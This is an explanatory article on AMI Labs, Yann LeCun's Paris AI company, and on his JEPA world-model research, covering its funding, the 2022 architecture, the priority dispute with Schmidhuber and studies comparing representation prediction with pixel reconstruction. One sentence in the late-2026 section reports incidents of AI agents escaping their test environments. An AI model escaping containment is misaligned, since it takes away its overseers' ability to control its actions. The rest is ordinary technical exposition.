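# The JEPA world-model research program behind Yann LeCun's AMI Labs

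## What is AMI Labs and what is it trying to build?

Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs, is an artificial intelligence company based in Paris. Yann LeCun co-founded it in December 2025 after leaving Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist. Its researchers want to build systems that learn from video and other sensor data how the physical world behaves, and that use this knowledge to predict the effects of their own actions. The company's central method is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun proposed in 2022.

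Most of the AI industry builds on large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly from text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. LeCun thinks LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence. In a talk that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he called the industry's bet on them "complete BS". AMI is his attempt to build an alternative.

### Founding, people and money

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often likened to a Nobel Prize for computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They won it for their work on deep learning, which underlies nearly all current AI. LeCun announced his departure from Meta in November 2025. A month later, Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that LeCun was in talks with investors at a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion.

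Accounts differ on when AMI began. It became a legal entity on December 15, 2025. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* puts the launch in January 2026, although the press was already writing about the venture in December. The company reserved the words "official launch" for its funding announcement on March 10, 2026.

LeCun chairs AMI, and Alexandre LeBrun runs it day to day as chief executive. LeBrun earlier led Nabla, a French company that makes software for doctors. Saining Xie, a specialist in how neural networks learn to represent images, is chief science officer, and Pascale Fung is chief research and innovation officer. Michael Rabbat, who worked on JEPA models with LeCun at Meta, heads the work on world models. Laurent Solly is chief operating officer. AMI's website also lists Min Lin on the founding team.

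AMI Labs' *Official launch* (March 2026) announced a first funding round of $1.03 billion, about €890 million. The co-leads were Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions (Jeff Bezos's investment office). Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota Ventures, the Singaporean state investor Temasek and the French public bank Bpifrance also took part. According to Cathay Capital's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026), the investors valued the company at $3.5 billion before the investment, or about $4.5 billion after it. At the time, this was the largest seed round (a startup's first substantial sale of shares) that any European company had raised. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) noted that AMI was less than three months old. The company had offices in Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore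 but no product to sell.

### The basic ideas, with a cup on a table

Most people who see a robot arm pushing a cup towards the edge of a table know the cup will fall if the arm keeps going. AMI wants to build a machine that can predict this too, by learning from observations of the world.

Each frame from the camera is a grid of coloured dots, or pixels, which a computer stores as hundreds of thousands of numbers. No single number means "cup" or "edge". To extract useful information from these numbers, researchers use a **neural network**, which is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. They run examples through the formula, measure how wrong each output is, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many millions of these corrections, the formula does its job fairly well, though nobody wrote the rules it follows.

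An **encoder** is a neural network that turns an input, here a camera frame, into a **representation**, which is a list of numbers meant to capture what matters in the frame. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) uses an encoder that cuts each image into squares 16 pixels wide and gives each square a list of 1,664 numbers. No one assigns a meaning to these numbers in advance. If the representation is good, two frames with the cup in the same spot but under different lamps should get similar numbers, and a frame with the cup on the floor should get numbers very different from both.

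Training requires correct answers to compare predictions with, and paying people to label data is expensive. **Self-supervised learning** avoids this expense by taking the answers from the data itself. For example, the network is given video of the cup near the edge and predicts the next second, which is then compared with the real footage. LLMs learn from text in the same way. Software first splits the text into **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it.

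An LLM is a **generative model**, which means it produces the data itself. This works extremely well for text, partly because the model can assign a probability to each token in a fixed list. A generative model of the cup video would have to produce pixels that show the glint moving over the glaze, the grain of the table, and, after the fall, the exact position of every shard. Much of this detail is unpredictable, even to someone who understands cups well. AMI's founders conclude that generative methods do not work well on sensor data. They propose to predict the *representation* of the later frame instead of its pixels, which is the core idea of JEPA. An encoder trained this way can leave out the positions of the shards and keep the fact that the cup is on the floor in pieces.

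Others in the field disagree about generative methods. VentureBeat reports that World Labs, computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company, uses a generative model to build whole 3D scenes from a text prompt or an image.

The term **world model** predates these companies. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that people carry in their minds a small-scale model of reality and of their own possible actions, which lets them try out alternatives before committing to one. LeCun uses the term similarly, to mean whatever lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions" (quoted from a podcast in O'Brien (2026), *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*).

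A network can learn from enough video that cups pushed over an edge fall, but video alone can't show it what a particular command to a particular motor will do to a cup. To learn that, the predictor needs the action as a second input, and it needs training data that records the robot's actions alongside the pictures. Such data is scarce compared with the text and video on the internet. Zholus and colleagues pooled 23 public datasets from 12 kinds of robot and got 6,692 hours.

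**Planning** is then a search. Someone gives the robot a goal, such as a photograph of the cup in the middle of the table, and the encoder turns it into a representation. The planner proposes many sequences of movements. For each one, the world model predicts the resulting representation, and the planner measures how far that is from the goal representation. A long push to the right scores badly because the model predicts that the cup will end up on the floor. If the model is accurate, the robot can reject that push without knocking the cup off the table. A short pull to the left scores well, so the robot carries it out, looks again and makes a new plan.

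Jiang (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, an article for a Chinese science magazine, uses nearly the same scene to explain why world models attract researchers. When asked what happens to a glass knocked off a table, a chatbot gives several hundred words on potential energy and stress waves, while a child of five or six says that the glass broke. The contrast illustrates the intuition behind AMI, but it is weak evidence because the chatbot's answer is also correct. If LeCun is right, the chatbot lacks something it could use to control an arm.

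### The four aims

AMI says it is building systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and are controllable and safe.

Understanding the real world means predicting what cups, liquids, machines or patients will do from noisy, continuous data. AMI uses "reasoning and planning" to mean the search over actions just described. Persistent memory would let a robot remember that the cup rolled under the sofa ten minutes ago. Judging by published JEPA work, this capability looks the furthest off of the four. For example, the predictor in RoboJEPA uses at most eight past time steps, a limit meant to keep it reliable over long chains of predictions.

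LeCun bases the fourth aim on the systems' design. People give them goals, and "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those ..." he told Newsweek in an interview quoted by VentureBeat. AMI also describes planning "subject to safety guardrails," in which the planner would reject any sequence of movements whose predicted outcome breaks a rule, such as one against spilling hot coffee on someone. Both ideas depend on accurate predictions and well-written goals and rules.

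### Which models are AMI's?

AMI Labs builds on research that began with LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which laid out a complete thinking machine made of several modules, including a JEPA world model. I-JEPA (2023) applied JEPA to still images by predicting the representations of hidden parts of a picture. V-JEPA (2024) did the same for video. V-JEPA 2 (2025) came with a version that takes a robot's actions as input and can therefore plan. In late 2025, LeCun took the agenda from Meta to AMI Labs.

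Meta's researchers built I-JEPA, V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2, and none of these models belongs to AMI. The two organizations' work is easy to confuse because the names and people overlap. Meta used the phrase "advanced machine intelligence (AMI)" in the title of its February 2024 announcement, *V-JEPA* (2024), almost two years before a company of that name existed. Much of what AMI's staff published during 2026 still listed earlier employers, since research takes months to write up.

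*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, October 2026) is a clear example of AMI's own work, though the company shares credit for it with universities. It stacks several JEPAs so that the upper ones plan further ahead in less detail and pass subgoals to the lower ones. All five authors, including LeCun and Rabbat, list Advanced Machine Intelligence as an affiliation. Four also list another institution: New York University for Zhang and LeCun, the French institute INRIA for Basile Terver, and Brown University for Randall Balestriero. Zhang is a doctoral student who joined AMI as a research intern in May.

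RoboJEPA, which appeared in the same week, lists its authors' affiliations as Meta's research laboratory FAIR and three research institutions in Montreal, not AMI, and its code is in Meta's public repository. People often count it as AMI's too. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026), from a newsletter that follows the company, treats the model as AMI's boldest public bet. The confusion arises because Mahmoud Assran, one of the paper's three joint last authors, is listed there under Meta, while the same issue of the newsletter reports that he has joined AMI in Montreal as a founding scientist. RoboJEPA is therefore evidence about how well the method works, but not about what AMI has done with its billion dollars.

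### The company in late 2026

AMI lists industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare as its target fields. In these fields, a wrong prediction can cost money or hurt someone, and the data comes more from sensors than from documents. The first partner AMI announced is Nabla, whose software generates medical notes from the audio of consultations. According to VentureBeat, the two companies want to use world models to simulate how a busy clinic runs and to reduce the mental load on staff. Nabla is LeBrun's earlier company, so the partnership is weak evidence that outside customers want what AMI is making.

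AMI still had no product by the autumn. French Tech Journal's October survey of the company covers papers, code and new hires, and describes H-JEPA as research. No launch or second funding round had come to light by late November. This fits how AMI presented itself from the start, as a research organisation that might need about five years to develop something it could sell. But the investment-research site Sacra observes that everything depends on the seed money lasting until the research produces something businesses will pay for.

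Meanwhile LeCun was in the news mostly for his opinions. In October he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments were "totally preventable" and came from bad engineering. Le Monde Informatique's *Yann LeCun accuse le patron d'Anthropic de vouloir freiner les modèles d'IA* (2026) reports that in November he accused Dario Amodei, the head of the LLM company Anthropic, of exaggerating the dangers of open models, which anyone can download and run, in order to keep control of the industry. Amodei had written in July that he did not want to ban such models but wanted safety checks on the most powerful ones.

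AMI promises to work with other researchers "via open publications and open source", and its chairman also advocates openness. Metavert quotes LeBrun's reason: "We think things move faster when they're open". The H-JEPA paper fits the promise because it came with its code, but H-JEPA is a small research model, so AMI gives little away by sharing it.

A large model would be harder to release openly, especially one trained at great expense on data from a partner's factory or hospital. The partner might refuse to allow it, and investors who put in a billion dollars will at some point want the company to own something that competitors cannot download. It is unclear from AMI's wording whether "open source" would include such a model. For now, the largest JEPA predictor, Meta's 8-billion-parameter RoboJEPA, is free to download.

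## What did LeCun propose in 2022?

The models that Meta and AMI have published are parts of a larger design. LeCun described this design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (June 2022), when he worked at both Meta and New York University (NYU). The paper is about 60 pages long and contains no experiments, and he says that almost all of its ideas are old.

The paper begins by contrasting a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours, with driving software, which needs huge amounts of expert data and millions of simulated trials and is still less reliable. LeCun argues that the teenager already has a world model, learned mostly by watching, and can use it to predict that taking a bend too fast is a bad idea without first skidding off the road. He explores how a machine could learn such a model and use it to plan at both fine and broad levels of detail. In ZDNET's *Meta's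 AI guru LeCun*, an interview from later that year, he compared the result to the basic principles of a rocket, without the details of how to build one.

### Six modules and one decision

The design has six modules, all differentiable, which means software can calculate how a small change to any module's input would change the final result. It can therefore trace a bad predicted outcome back to the action that caused it.

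Suppose a robot arm has to move a cup from the edge of a table to the middle. The **configurator** prepares the other modules for this task. It might tune them to track the cup's position and ignore the pattern on the tablecloth. The **perception** module encodes the camera frame as a representation, s₀, which is an estimate of the current state of the world.

The **actor** proposes a sequence of actions, a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, such as closing the gripper, lifting and moving left. The **world model** predicts the state that follows each one:

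sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ)

It also estimates what the sensors miss, such as where the handle is on the far side of the cup.

The **cost** module gives each predicted state a number called its energy, which LeCun likens to discomfort. This number has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

Engineers write the intrinsic cost (IC), which later training cannot change. It could include terms for excessive force on a robot's arm, dangerous heat or a low battery, and even for curiosity or for pain in nearby people. The trainable cost (TC), also called the critic, estimates how much intrinsic cost lies ahead. For example, a well-trained critic gives a high energy to a cup teetering on an edge, before any harm occurs, because similar states have led to falls. Both costs are weighted sums of simpler terms. The configurator sets the weights, which lets one machine pursue different goals at different times.

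The actor adds up the energy over the whole predicted sequence and changes the actions to lower the total. If the total varies smoothly with the actions, the gradient shows which way to change each one. If a tiny change in an action can make the grip slip, gradients help little, and the actor has to search another way. The arm then carries out the first action or first few, the camera takes a new frame, and the process repeats.

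The **short-term memory** stores states and their costs. To train the critic, the system retrieves an old state and the intrinsic cost from some time later, then adjusts the critic to predict that cost from the state. The paper also proposes storing the state of the world in this memory as separate entries, so that if someone carries a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room, only the entries for the bottle and the two rooms need to change.

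### Mode 1 and Mode 2

The cup example shows what LeCun calls Mode 2, in which the machine plans with its world model. In Mode 1, it reacts without predicting outcomes or comparing alternatives. A network called the policy maps the current state directly to an action, a₀ = A(s₀), in one pass. LeCun borrows the distinction from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who described a fast System 1 and a slow System 2 in human thinking.

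Mode 2 takes a lot of computation because it runs the world model many times for every decision. The design also has only one world model, which the configurator adapts to each task, so the machine can plan only one complex task at a time. LeCun speculates that people have the same limit for the same reason. Policies take less computation, and many can run at once.

Planning can also train a policy. The machine first works out a good action sequence in Mode 2, then adjusts the policy until its output for each state is close to the action the planner chose. After enough repetitions, the policy can handle the task without the planner, much as a practised driver changes gear without thinking. The policy can also give Mode 2 a first guess, which shortens the search. But a policy trained this way copies the planner's mistakes too.

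### The JEPA formula

JEPA is the paper's proposal for the world model, which LeCun considers the hardest part of the design. It takes two pieces of data, x and y, such as a video clip and the clip that follows it. One encoder turns x into a representation s_x, and a second encoder turns y into s_y. The two encoders can be different networks, so x could be video and y sound. A predictor then estimates s_y from s_x, with the help of an extra input z. The energy is the prediction error:

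E(x, y, z) = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

D is a measure of distance, for example the squared difference. The extra input z is a **latent variable**, which means that no sensor measures it and the system has to infer it. The system picks the z that gives the lowest energy, and this minimum is the energy of the pair:

F(x, y) = min over z of D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

A low F means that y is a plausible continuation of x.

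LeCun explains the purpose of z with the example of a car approaching a fork in the road. Suppose, for simplicity, that the representation is a single number, −1 for the left branch and +1 for the right, and that half of all cars take each branch. Without z, the predictor can make only one prediction, and the one with the smallest average squared error is 0, which represents a car driving straight into the divider. A car that turns left and ends up at −0.9 then gets an energy of 0.81, while a car that hits the divider gets 0, the best possible score.

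If z can be 0 or 1, the predictor can output −1 when z is 0 and +1 when z is 1, so the model represents two possible futures without averaging them. The car at −0.9 now has an energy of 0.01, and the car at the divider has an energy of 1.

The encoder for y deals with another kind of uncertainty. It can give the same s_y to every future where the car is in the same place, no matter how the leaves beside the road have moved, so z doesn't need to describe the leaves.

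The model fails if z can hold too much information. If z could take any value, the predictor could ignore s_x and copy z to its output. Some z would then predict each outcome perfectly, so every outcome would have zero energy, even an implausible one such as a car ending up in a pond. LeCun suggests allowing z only a few discrete values, giving it fewer dimensions than s_y, forcing most of its entries to zero, or adding noise to it. With K discrete values, at most K predictions can have zero energy for a given x. Training also has to keep s_x and s_y informative, because otherwise the encoders can collapse to a constant output.

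### Energy and probability

Energies resemble probabilities, but they don't have to add up to anything. A standard formula turns one into the other:

P(y | x) = exp(−F(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the total of exp(−F) over every possible y. An LLM can calculate a total like this because its dictionary of tokens is finite. For video, the total would run over every possible clip, and LeCun told ZDNET that nobody knows how to compute it. An energy-based model doesn't need the total, because it only has to give compatible pairs a lower energy than incompatible ones.

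The drawback is that a planner can tell from energies of 0.01 and 1 which of two futures is more plausible, but not how many times more plausible. It needs that ratio to weigh a small chance of a serious accident against a large chance of saving ten seconds.

The paper still uses probability to plan under uncertainty. The planner draws values of z from a probability distribution, predicts an outcome for each, and looks for actions whose cost is low on average, or both low on average and consistent. Sampling is feasible because z is much smaller than a video. *Var-JEPA* (Gögl and Yau, 2026) goes further, giving the whole architecture a probabilistic formulation that links it to generative models. The gap between LeCun's approach and probabilistic modeling therefore looks narrower than his remarks about "religious probabilists" suggest.

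### From an office at NYU to Paris

A planner that works movement by movement cannot plan a long journey. For a 12-hour trip, if the traveller's body needs ten new muscle commands a second, the planner would have to choose 432,000 commands in a row. Uncertainty makes this worse, because the number of possible futures multiplies with each step. If z has two possible values at every step, there are 1,024 futures after ten steps and about a trillion after forty.

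In the 2022 paper, LeCun proposes stacking JEPAs in a hierarchy (H-JEPA). Each upper level takes the representations of the level below as its input and discards more of their detail, which lets it predict further ahead. He explains this with a commute to work in the paper, but in talks he prefers a trip of his own. The slides for his April lecture at Brown University, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), use a trip from his NYU office to Paris.

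The upper level's goal is to reduce the distance to Paris. Its plan might have only two steps, getting to the airport and catching a plane. The plan leaves out lifts, kerbs and traffic lights, which nobody could predict hours ahead. The first step sets the goal for the level below, which is to reduce the distance to the airport. The plan at that level is to go down to the street and take a taxi. Further levels could break "going down to the street" into standing up, walking to the door and so on, down to the control of individual muscles.

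Latent variables represent what is still unknown at each level. Examples in the slides include which airline to fly with, whether to leave from Newark or JFK, and how bad the traffic is.

In the formal version, the upper level's "actions" are conditions that the lower level has to meet. A cost module measures how far the lower level's predicted state is from meeting them, and the lower level searches for actions that reduce this cost. If there are no taxis, the lower level can look for a train without changing the upper plan. But if traffic makes the flight impossible to catch, the upper plan is wrong, and a purely top-down planner detects this too late. LeCun therefore recommends optimising all the levels together.

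### Older ideas and the dispute over credit

LeCun credits Craik with the idea of a world model and traces the planning method to optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system at the lowest cost. His slides cite a 1962 procedure by Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson that uses gradients to improve a planned sequence of actions. Control engineers have long used the cycle of planning, acting and replanning from the cup example, which they call **model-predictive control**. Their models usually came from known physics, but in the 2022 design the machine learns both the model and part of the cost.

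Researchers began using neural networks in this field in the late 1980s. In 1990 Derrick Nguyen and Bernard Widrow trained one network to predict how a truck would move, then used it to train a second network to reverse the truck. The same year, Jürgen Schmidhuber described a pair of recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next. One chose actions and the other predicted their results, so the first could learn from those predictions in what he called mental experiments. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber built a modern version. It compressed video frames into short codes, learned to predict the next code, and trained a small controller using only those predictions. Unlike a JEPA, it learned its codes by reconstructing the pixels.

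LeCun's paper cites Ha and Schmidhuber, but Schmidhuber thinks LeCun owes him far more credit. DeSegur's *The Eighty-Year Argument* traces the quarrel from July 2022, when Schmidhuber accused LeCun of rehashing work from 1990 to 2015 without citing it. In March 2026, Schmidhuber argued more specifically that JEPA is "essentially identical" to predictability maximization, a method he and his student Daniel Prelinger developed in 1992.

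Lifeboat Foundation's *The 2022 JEPA is essentially the 1992 PMAX* reproduces Schmidhuber's description of PMAX. In its simplest form, one network compresses an input into a code from which it can rebuild that input. A second network receives a different but related input and learns to predict the code. The first network is also trained to make its code easier to predict while keeping enough information about its input. Schmidhuber reports that PMAX outperformed a competing method on a small stereo vision task.

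LeCun replied in 2022 that differentiable world models came from control theory, and that other researchers had used neural networks for them before Schmidhuber did. He told ZDNET that it is easy to write down an idea, but much harder to make it work on a real problem and explain why it works. Schmidhuber responded, also in ZDNET, that inventors deserve credit for inventing and popularisers for popularising. In April 2026, according to DeSegur, LeCun wrote: "I did not 'invent' world models, and neither did Juergen." He also joked that he had invented everything in high school by writing f(x) = 0, since every theory is a special case of it.

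Schmidhuber has a strong case on the training principle. His 1992 method and JEPA both predict one learned code from another, and both need some pressure to keep the codes informative. The history of control theory doesn't weaken that case, because it concerns planning rather than how to learn the codes. His case is weaker for the 2022 design as a whole, because his account of the 1992 method includes no action input or latent variable like z, and he relies on his other papers for planning and hierarchy. LeCun also disclaimed priority for most of his paper, though he listed H-JEPA and a family of training methods among its main original contributions. DeSegur finds that later JEPA papers, from I-JEPA to LeWorldModel in March 2026, don't cite the 1992 work either.

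In *How New are Yann LeCun's “New” Ideas?*, the psychologist Gary Marcus complains that LeCun's 2022 criticisms of deep learning are similar to ones Marcus published in 2018.

### What existed by late 2026

LeCun's April slides still describe the complete architecture as a "long-term vision". Progress since 2022 has been very uneven across the modules:

| Module | Built by late 2026 | Still missing or at an early stage |
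|---|---|---|
| Perception | Encoders such as I-JEPA and V-JEPA 2, the latter trained on about a million hours of video | Adjustment to the task by a configurator |
| World model | Predictors that take actions as input, up to the 8-billion-parameter RoboJEPA; a small hierarchical version in H-JEPA | Routine use of z to represent several possible futures |
| Intrinsic cost | A distance to a goal that a person supplies | Built-in drives such as curiosity |
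| Critic | No clear example in the main JEPA planners | A learned estimate of future intrinsic cost |
| Actor | Mode 2 search over action sequences | Routine distillation of plans into Mode 1 skills |
| Short-term memory | A short window of past steps, at most eight in RoboJEPA | A lasting store with entries that the system can update |
| Configurator | No public working version | The whole module |

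The world model has come furthest. Zhang, Terver and colleagues built a small version of H-JEPA in their October paper, after DeSegur wrote in 2026 that nobody had yet built it. Researchers have given the latent variable, z, less attention. In V-JEPA 2, the predictor's extra input is the position of the hidden patches during video training, and the robot's action in the robot version. Both are supplied in advance, so the system has nothing to infer. LeCun's slides include work on inferring unseen actions from video, which is closer to the original idea of z.

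The intrinsic cost has lagged behind and also changed in character. In 2022 LeCun imagined an agent with something like hunger, fear and curiosity, and he expected such machines to have the equivalent of emotions. The planning diagrams in his 2026 slides instead show a task objective and guardrail objectives. LeWorldModel, a JEPA small enough to train on one graphics processor, compares its predictions with an image of the goal. This is enough to test a planner on an assigned task, but it gives a robot no reason to explore without an assigned goal.

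The biggest gap is the configurator, which is supposed to break a complex task into subgoals and set up every other module for each one. LeCun called it the most mysterious part of the proposal and left open how it could learn to do this. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* criticizes it as mostly a placeholder for interactions between modules that LeCun would rather not think about. H-JEPA now sets subgoals, but people still choose the overall goal, and engineers still define the planner's costs by hand.

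## Why predict representations rather than pixels or tokens?

The case for JEPA starts from the fact that nobody can predict everything a camera will record. It has four steps:

1. Data from cameras and other sensors is continuous and noisy, and part of it is unpredictable.
2. A generative model has to account for every detail of this data, including the unpredictable part.
3. It therefore wastes capacity on details that don't matter, or produces a blur.
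4. A model that predicts representations can leave out what it cannot predict, and use its capacity for the rest.

LeCun makes this case in his Brown slides, though he exempts text.

A model that predicts pixels could waste capacity on unimportant detail, as a rough calculation shows. In a frame of 256 by 256 pixels, a ball of 100 pixels covers about 0.15% of the picture. The usual training loss, squared error, weights every pixel equally. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, missing a bright ball on a dark background adds about as much to the loss as getting the whole background wrong by 0.04. A model can therefore lower its loss more by improving the background than by finding the ball.

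### A ball that goes left or right

Suppose a ball is in the middle of a strip three pixels wide and is about to move left or right with equal chance. The next frame will be either (1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1), where 1 is bright and 0 is dark.

A model that always predicts "left" has a squared error of 0 half the time and 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 the other half, for an average of 1. A model that predicts the average of the two frames, (0.5, 0, 0.5), always has a squared error of 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.5. Training therefore favours the average, which shows two faint balls and matches neither possible future. In real video the ball could end up in hundreds of places, so the average is a blur. To illustrate the problem, LeCun's slides show blurry predictions from a 2016 paper he wrote with Mathieu and Couprie.

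Now suppose an encoder describes what happens next with two numbers. One is 1 if the ball is in motion, and the other is −1 for left or +1 for right. The best prediction is (1, 0), with an average squared error of 1. If the encoder drops the direction and keeps only "in motion", the predictor can output 1 and be exactly right every time. Training pushes the encoder to drop the direction, and by the same process it can drop the movement of leaves in the wind. (An encoder that dropped everything would also have zero error, which is the problem of collapse.)

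### When the lost detail matters

A robot goalkeeper needs to know which way the ball is going. JEPAs for video typically use the same encoder, or a slowly updated copy of it, for present and future frames. If that encoder can't distinguish left from right in future frames, it can't do so in the current camera image either. Even after the ball had set off to the left, the robot would detect that it was moving but couldn't tell which way to dive.

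The risk is lower for real balls, because a ball that has started moving left usually continues left. Its direction helps predict later frames, so training favors keeping it. The risk is greatest for details that change at random at every step.

*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) builds such a case. Each image is 12 by 12 pixels, with a background that changes predictably and a corner patch that takes one of two values at random at each step. The agent earns a reward only if its action matches the patch. Pendharkar trained the same encoder in several ways, then used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the finished representations, to test whether they still contained the patch's value.

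The probe was right 51% of the time after JEPA training, about as good as tossing a coin, and 100% of the time after training on pixel reconstruction. The JEPA encoder had not collapsed, since its representations still varied in many ways. Enlarging them from 16 numbers to 1,024 raised the probe's accuracy only to 56%. Reward labels on 2% of the steps brought accuracy to 77%, and labels on 5% brought it to 100%. But someone has to supply those rewards, which gives up some of the appeal of self-supervised learning.

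Unpredictability may not fully explain the result. In another version, the agent's action switches the patch, so a JEPA that receives the action could in principle predict the switch, but the probe still scored only 51%. Some of the loss may therefore come from how these very small models train. Pendharkar did not test large models such as V-JEPA 2.

### When does dropping detail help?

*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact answer for linear models. Randall Balestriero, a co-author, has also developed a JEPA training method with LeCun. The data in the paper mixes signal needed for a later task with irrelevant noise. Training uses altered copies of each example, such as a cropped or blurred photo. A reconstruction model learns to restore the original from an altered copy, while a joint-embedding model learns to give two altered copies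 of the same example similar representations.

Both methods can learn to ignore the noise if the alterations contain enough noise of the same kind. The number α measures how much they contain. With unlimited data and one noise component, each method finds the signal only if α² is above a threshold:

Reconstruction: α² > v/η² − θ/v − 1

Joint embedding: α² > (1 − δ)/δ − θ/v

Here v is the variance of the noise, and θ is the variance that other alterations add to the noise component. η and δ depend only on the signal and on how much the alterations disturb it. Only the threshold for reconstruction contains the term v/η², which grows without limit as the noise gets stronger.

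If a signal has a variance of 1, the alterations add a variance of 1 to it, and θ = 0, then η² and δ are both 0.5, and the joint-embedding threshold is 1 however strong the noise is. With a noise variance of 4, the reconstruction threshold is 7, so joint embedding is easier to get right. With a noise variance of 0.25, the reconstruction threshold is −0.5, so reconstruction works without any matching noise. In this example, the two methods are equally demanding when the noise is as strong as the signal. Strong noise makes reconstruction harder because a reconstruction model with a small representation keeps whatever explains most of the variation in the data, and strong noise explains more of it than the signal does.

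Van Assel and colleagues also tested deep networks on photographs from 100 categories, which they corrupted with pixelation, random noise or zoom blur. They compared a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by filling in missing pixels, with the joint-embedding networks DINO and BYOL. Between the mildest and most severe corruption, linear-probe accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for MAE, 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL. This agrees with the theory, but the test favors joint embedding because the corruption is irrelevant to the task by design. BYOL also used a different type of network from the other two.

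*How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (Littwin, Saremi and colleagues at Apple, 2024) studies how the two kinds of training treat individual features in deep linear networks, where each of L layers only multiplies its input by a matrix. It describes each feature by its covariance λ, which measures how strongly the feature varies together with its target, and its regression coefficient ρ = λ/σ², where σ² is the feature's own variance. Adding random noise to a feature raises σ² and lowers ρ, but leaves λ unchanged.

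At the end of training, an L-layer JEPA encoder weights a feature by ρ^L, while an L-layer MAE encoder weights it by ρ^(L/(L+1)). With five layers, JEPA gives a clean feature (ρ = 0.9) a weight of 0.59 and a noisy one (ρ = 0.5) a weight of 0.03, so the noisy feature almost disappears. The MAE weights are 0.92 and 0.56. With one layer, the JEPA weights would be 0.9 and 0.5, so the effect depends on depth.

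MAE and JEPA also learn features in different orders. MAE learns features with a high λ first, even if they are noisy. JEPA favours a high ρ as well as a high λ, and in one of the team's experiments this reversed MAE's order. The two methods can therefore end up with different features if training stops early. The proofs assume linear networks and features that don't mix with one another, and Littwin and colleagues leave open how far the results apply to practical models.

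### Backgrounds that never change

For video, Littwin and colleagues derive a formula that also points to a weakness:

ρ = γs/(s + n)

Here s is the feature's strength, n is the variance of its noise, and γ is the correlation between its values in successive frames. A feature that hardly changes has a γ close to 1, so a still background can have a higher ρ than a moving object.

Sobal, LeCun and colleagues had already found this problem in experiments, reported in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022). They trained models on a million 17-frame videos of a dot moving around a square, with the dot's movements as the actions. The background was either random noise or photographs, and it either changed at every frame or stayed fixed for the whole video. They then tested whether a linear probe could recover the dot's position.

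JEPAs did as well as reconstruction or better when the background kept changing, and they needed less tuning. They failed when the background stayed fixed, while reconstruction still worked up to a noise level of 1.5. The noise level sets how bright the background is relative to the dot.

Sobal and colleagues explain why. The encoder can copy part of the background and ignore the dot. The background is the same in every frame, so the predictor can repeat its input with no error. Each video has a different background, so the representations vary enough to satisfy the penalties against collapse. The total loss is zero, although the representation contains nothing about the dot. They suggest that a model trained on dashcam video might likewise encode the clouds and ignore the traffic.

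*Contrast encodes inductive bias* (Gulati and Nemenman, 2026) reproduced the failure and largely fixed it for contrastive JEPAs. These models learn to match each prediction to the representation of the correct frame and to distinguish it from the representations of other frames, called negatives. The negatives normally come from other videos, so a model can use a background unique to each video to tell them apart. Gulati and Nemenman instead took the negatives from other moments in the same video, where the fixed background doesn't help. The probe's error then stayed close to that of a network trained on the true positions, both for the moving dot and for real footage of a swinging pendulum with added noise.

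The fix works only if each video shows a wide enough range of motion, and noise that changes at an intermediate speed still causes errors. It also doesn't transfer directly to the main JEPA models, because I-JEPA, V-JEPA and LeWorldModel don't use negatives, and LeCun advises researchers to abandon contrastive methods. Sobal and colleagues had proposed other fixes, such as feeding the model the differences between frames or using a hierarchy to capture both fast and slow features.

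### The case for generative models

Researchers who build generative models can agree that the future is unpredictable and still reject LeCun's conclusion. The blur in the ball example comes from making a single prediction and scoring it by squared error. Modern generative models draw samples instead. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture or video remains. Different starting noise can lead to different futures, so a well-trained model would show the ball going left in about half its samples and right in the other half. An autoregressive model generates one token at a time, so once early tokens place the ball on the left, later tokens can stay consistent with them.

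In his slides, LeCun accepts that latent-variable models, including diffusion models, can produce a range of predictions, but adds that inferring the latent variable requires regularization. Blurring is therefore a much weaker objection to current generative models than to the video predictors of 2016.

Many generative models also predict in a compressed space. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach from Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 model to the Dreamer family. Dreamer's compressed state has a deterministic part and a random part, so it can represent several possible futures, and the system learns to act using sequences of these states. DreamerV3 trained stably in more than 150 environments without manual tuning. These models learn their states partly by reconstructing observations, but they can choose an action without generating each predicted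 frame. Wang and colleagues find that latent-dynamics models such as Dreamer, video generators and JEPAs increasingly use one another's methods.

Reconstruction also encourages a model to keep details whose importance nobody foresaw. Models trained to reconstruct kept Pendharkar's random patch and, at moderate noise levels, the dot in front of a fixed background. A representation large enough to reconstruct every frame perfectly would lose nothing. Real representations are smaller, and Van Assel and colleagues' theory implies that they can lose a weak signal among strong noise.

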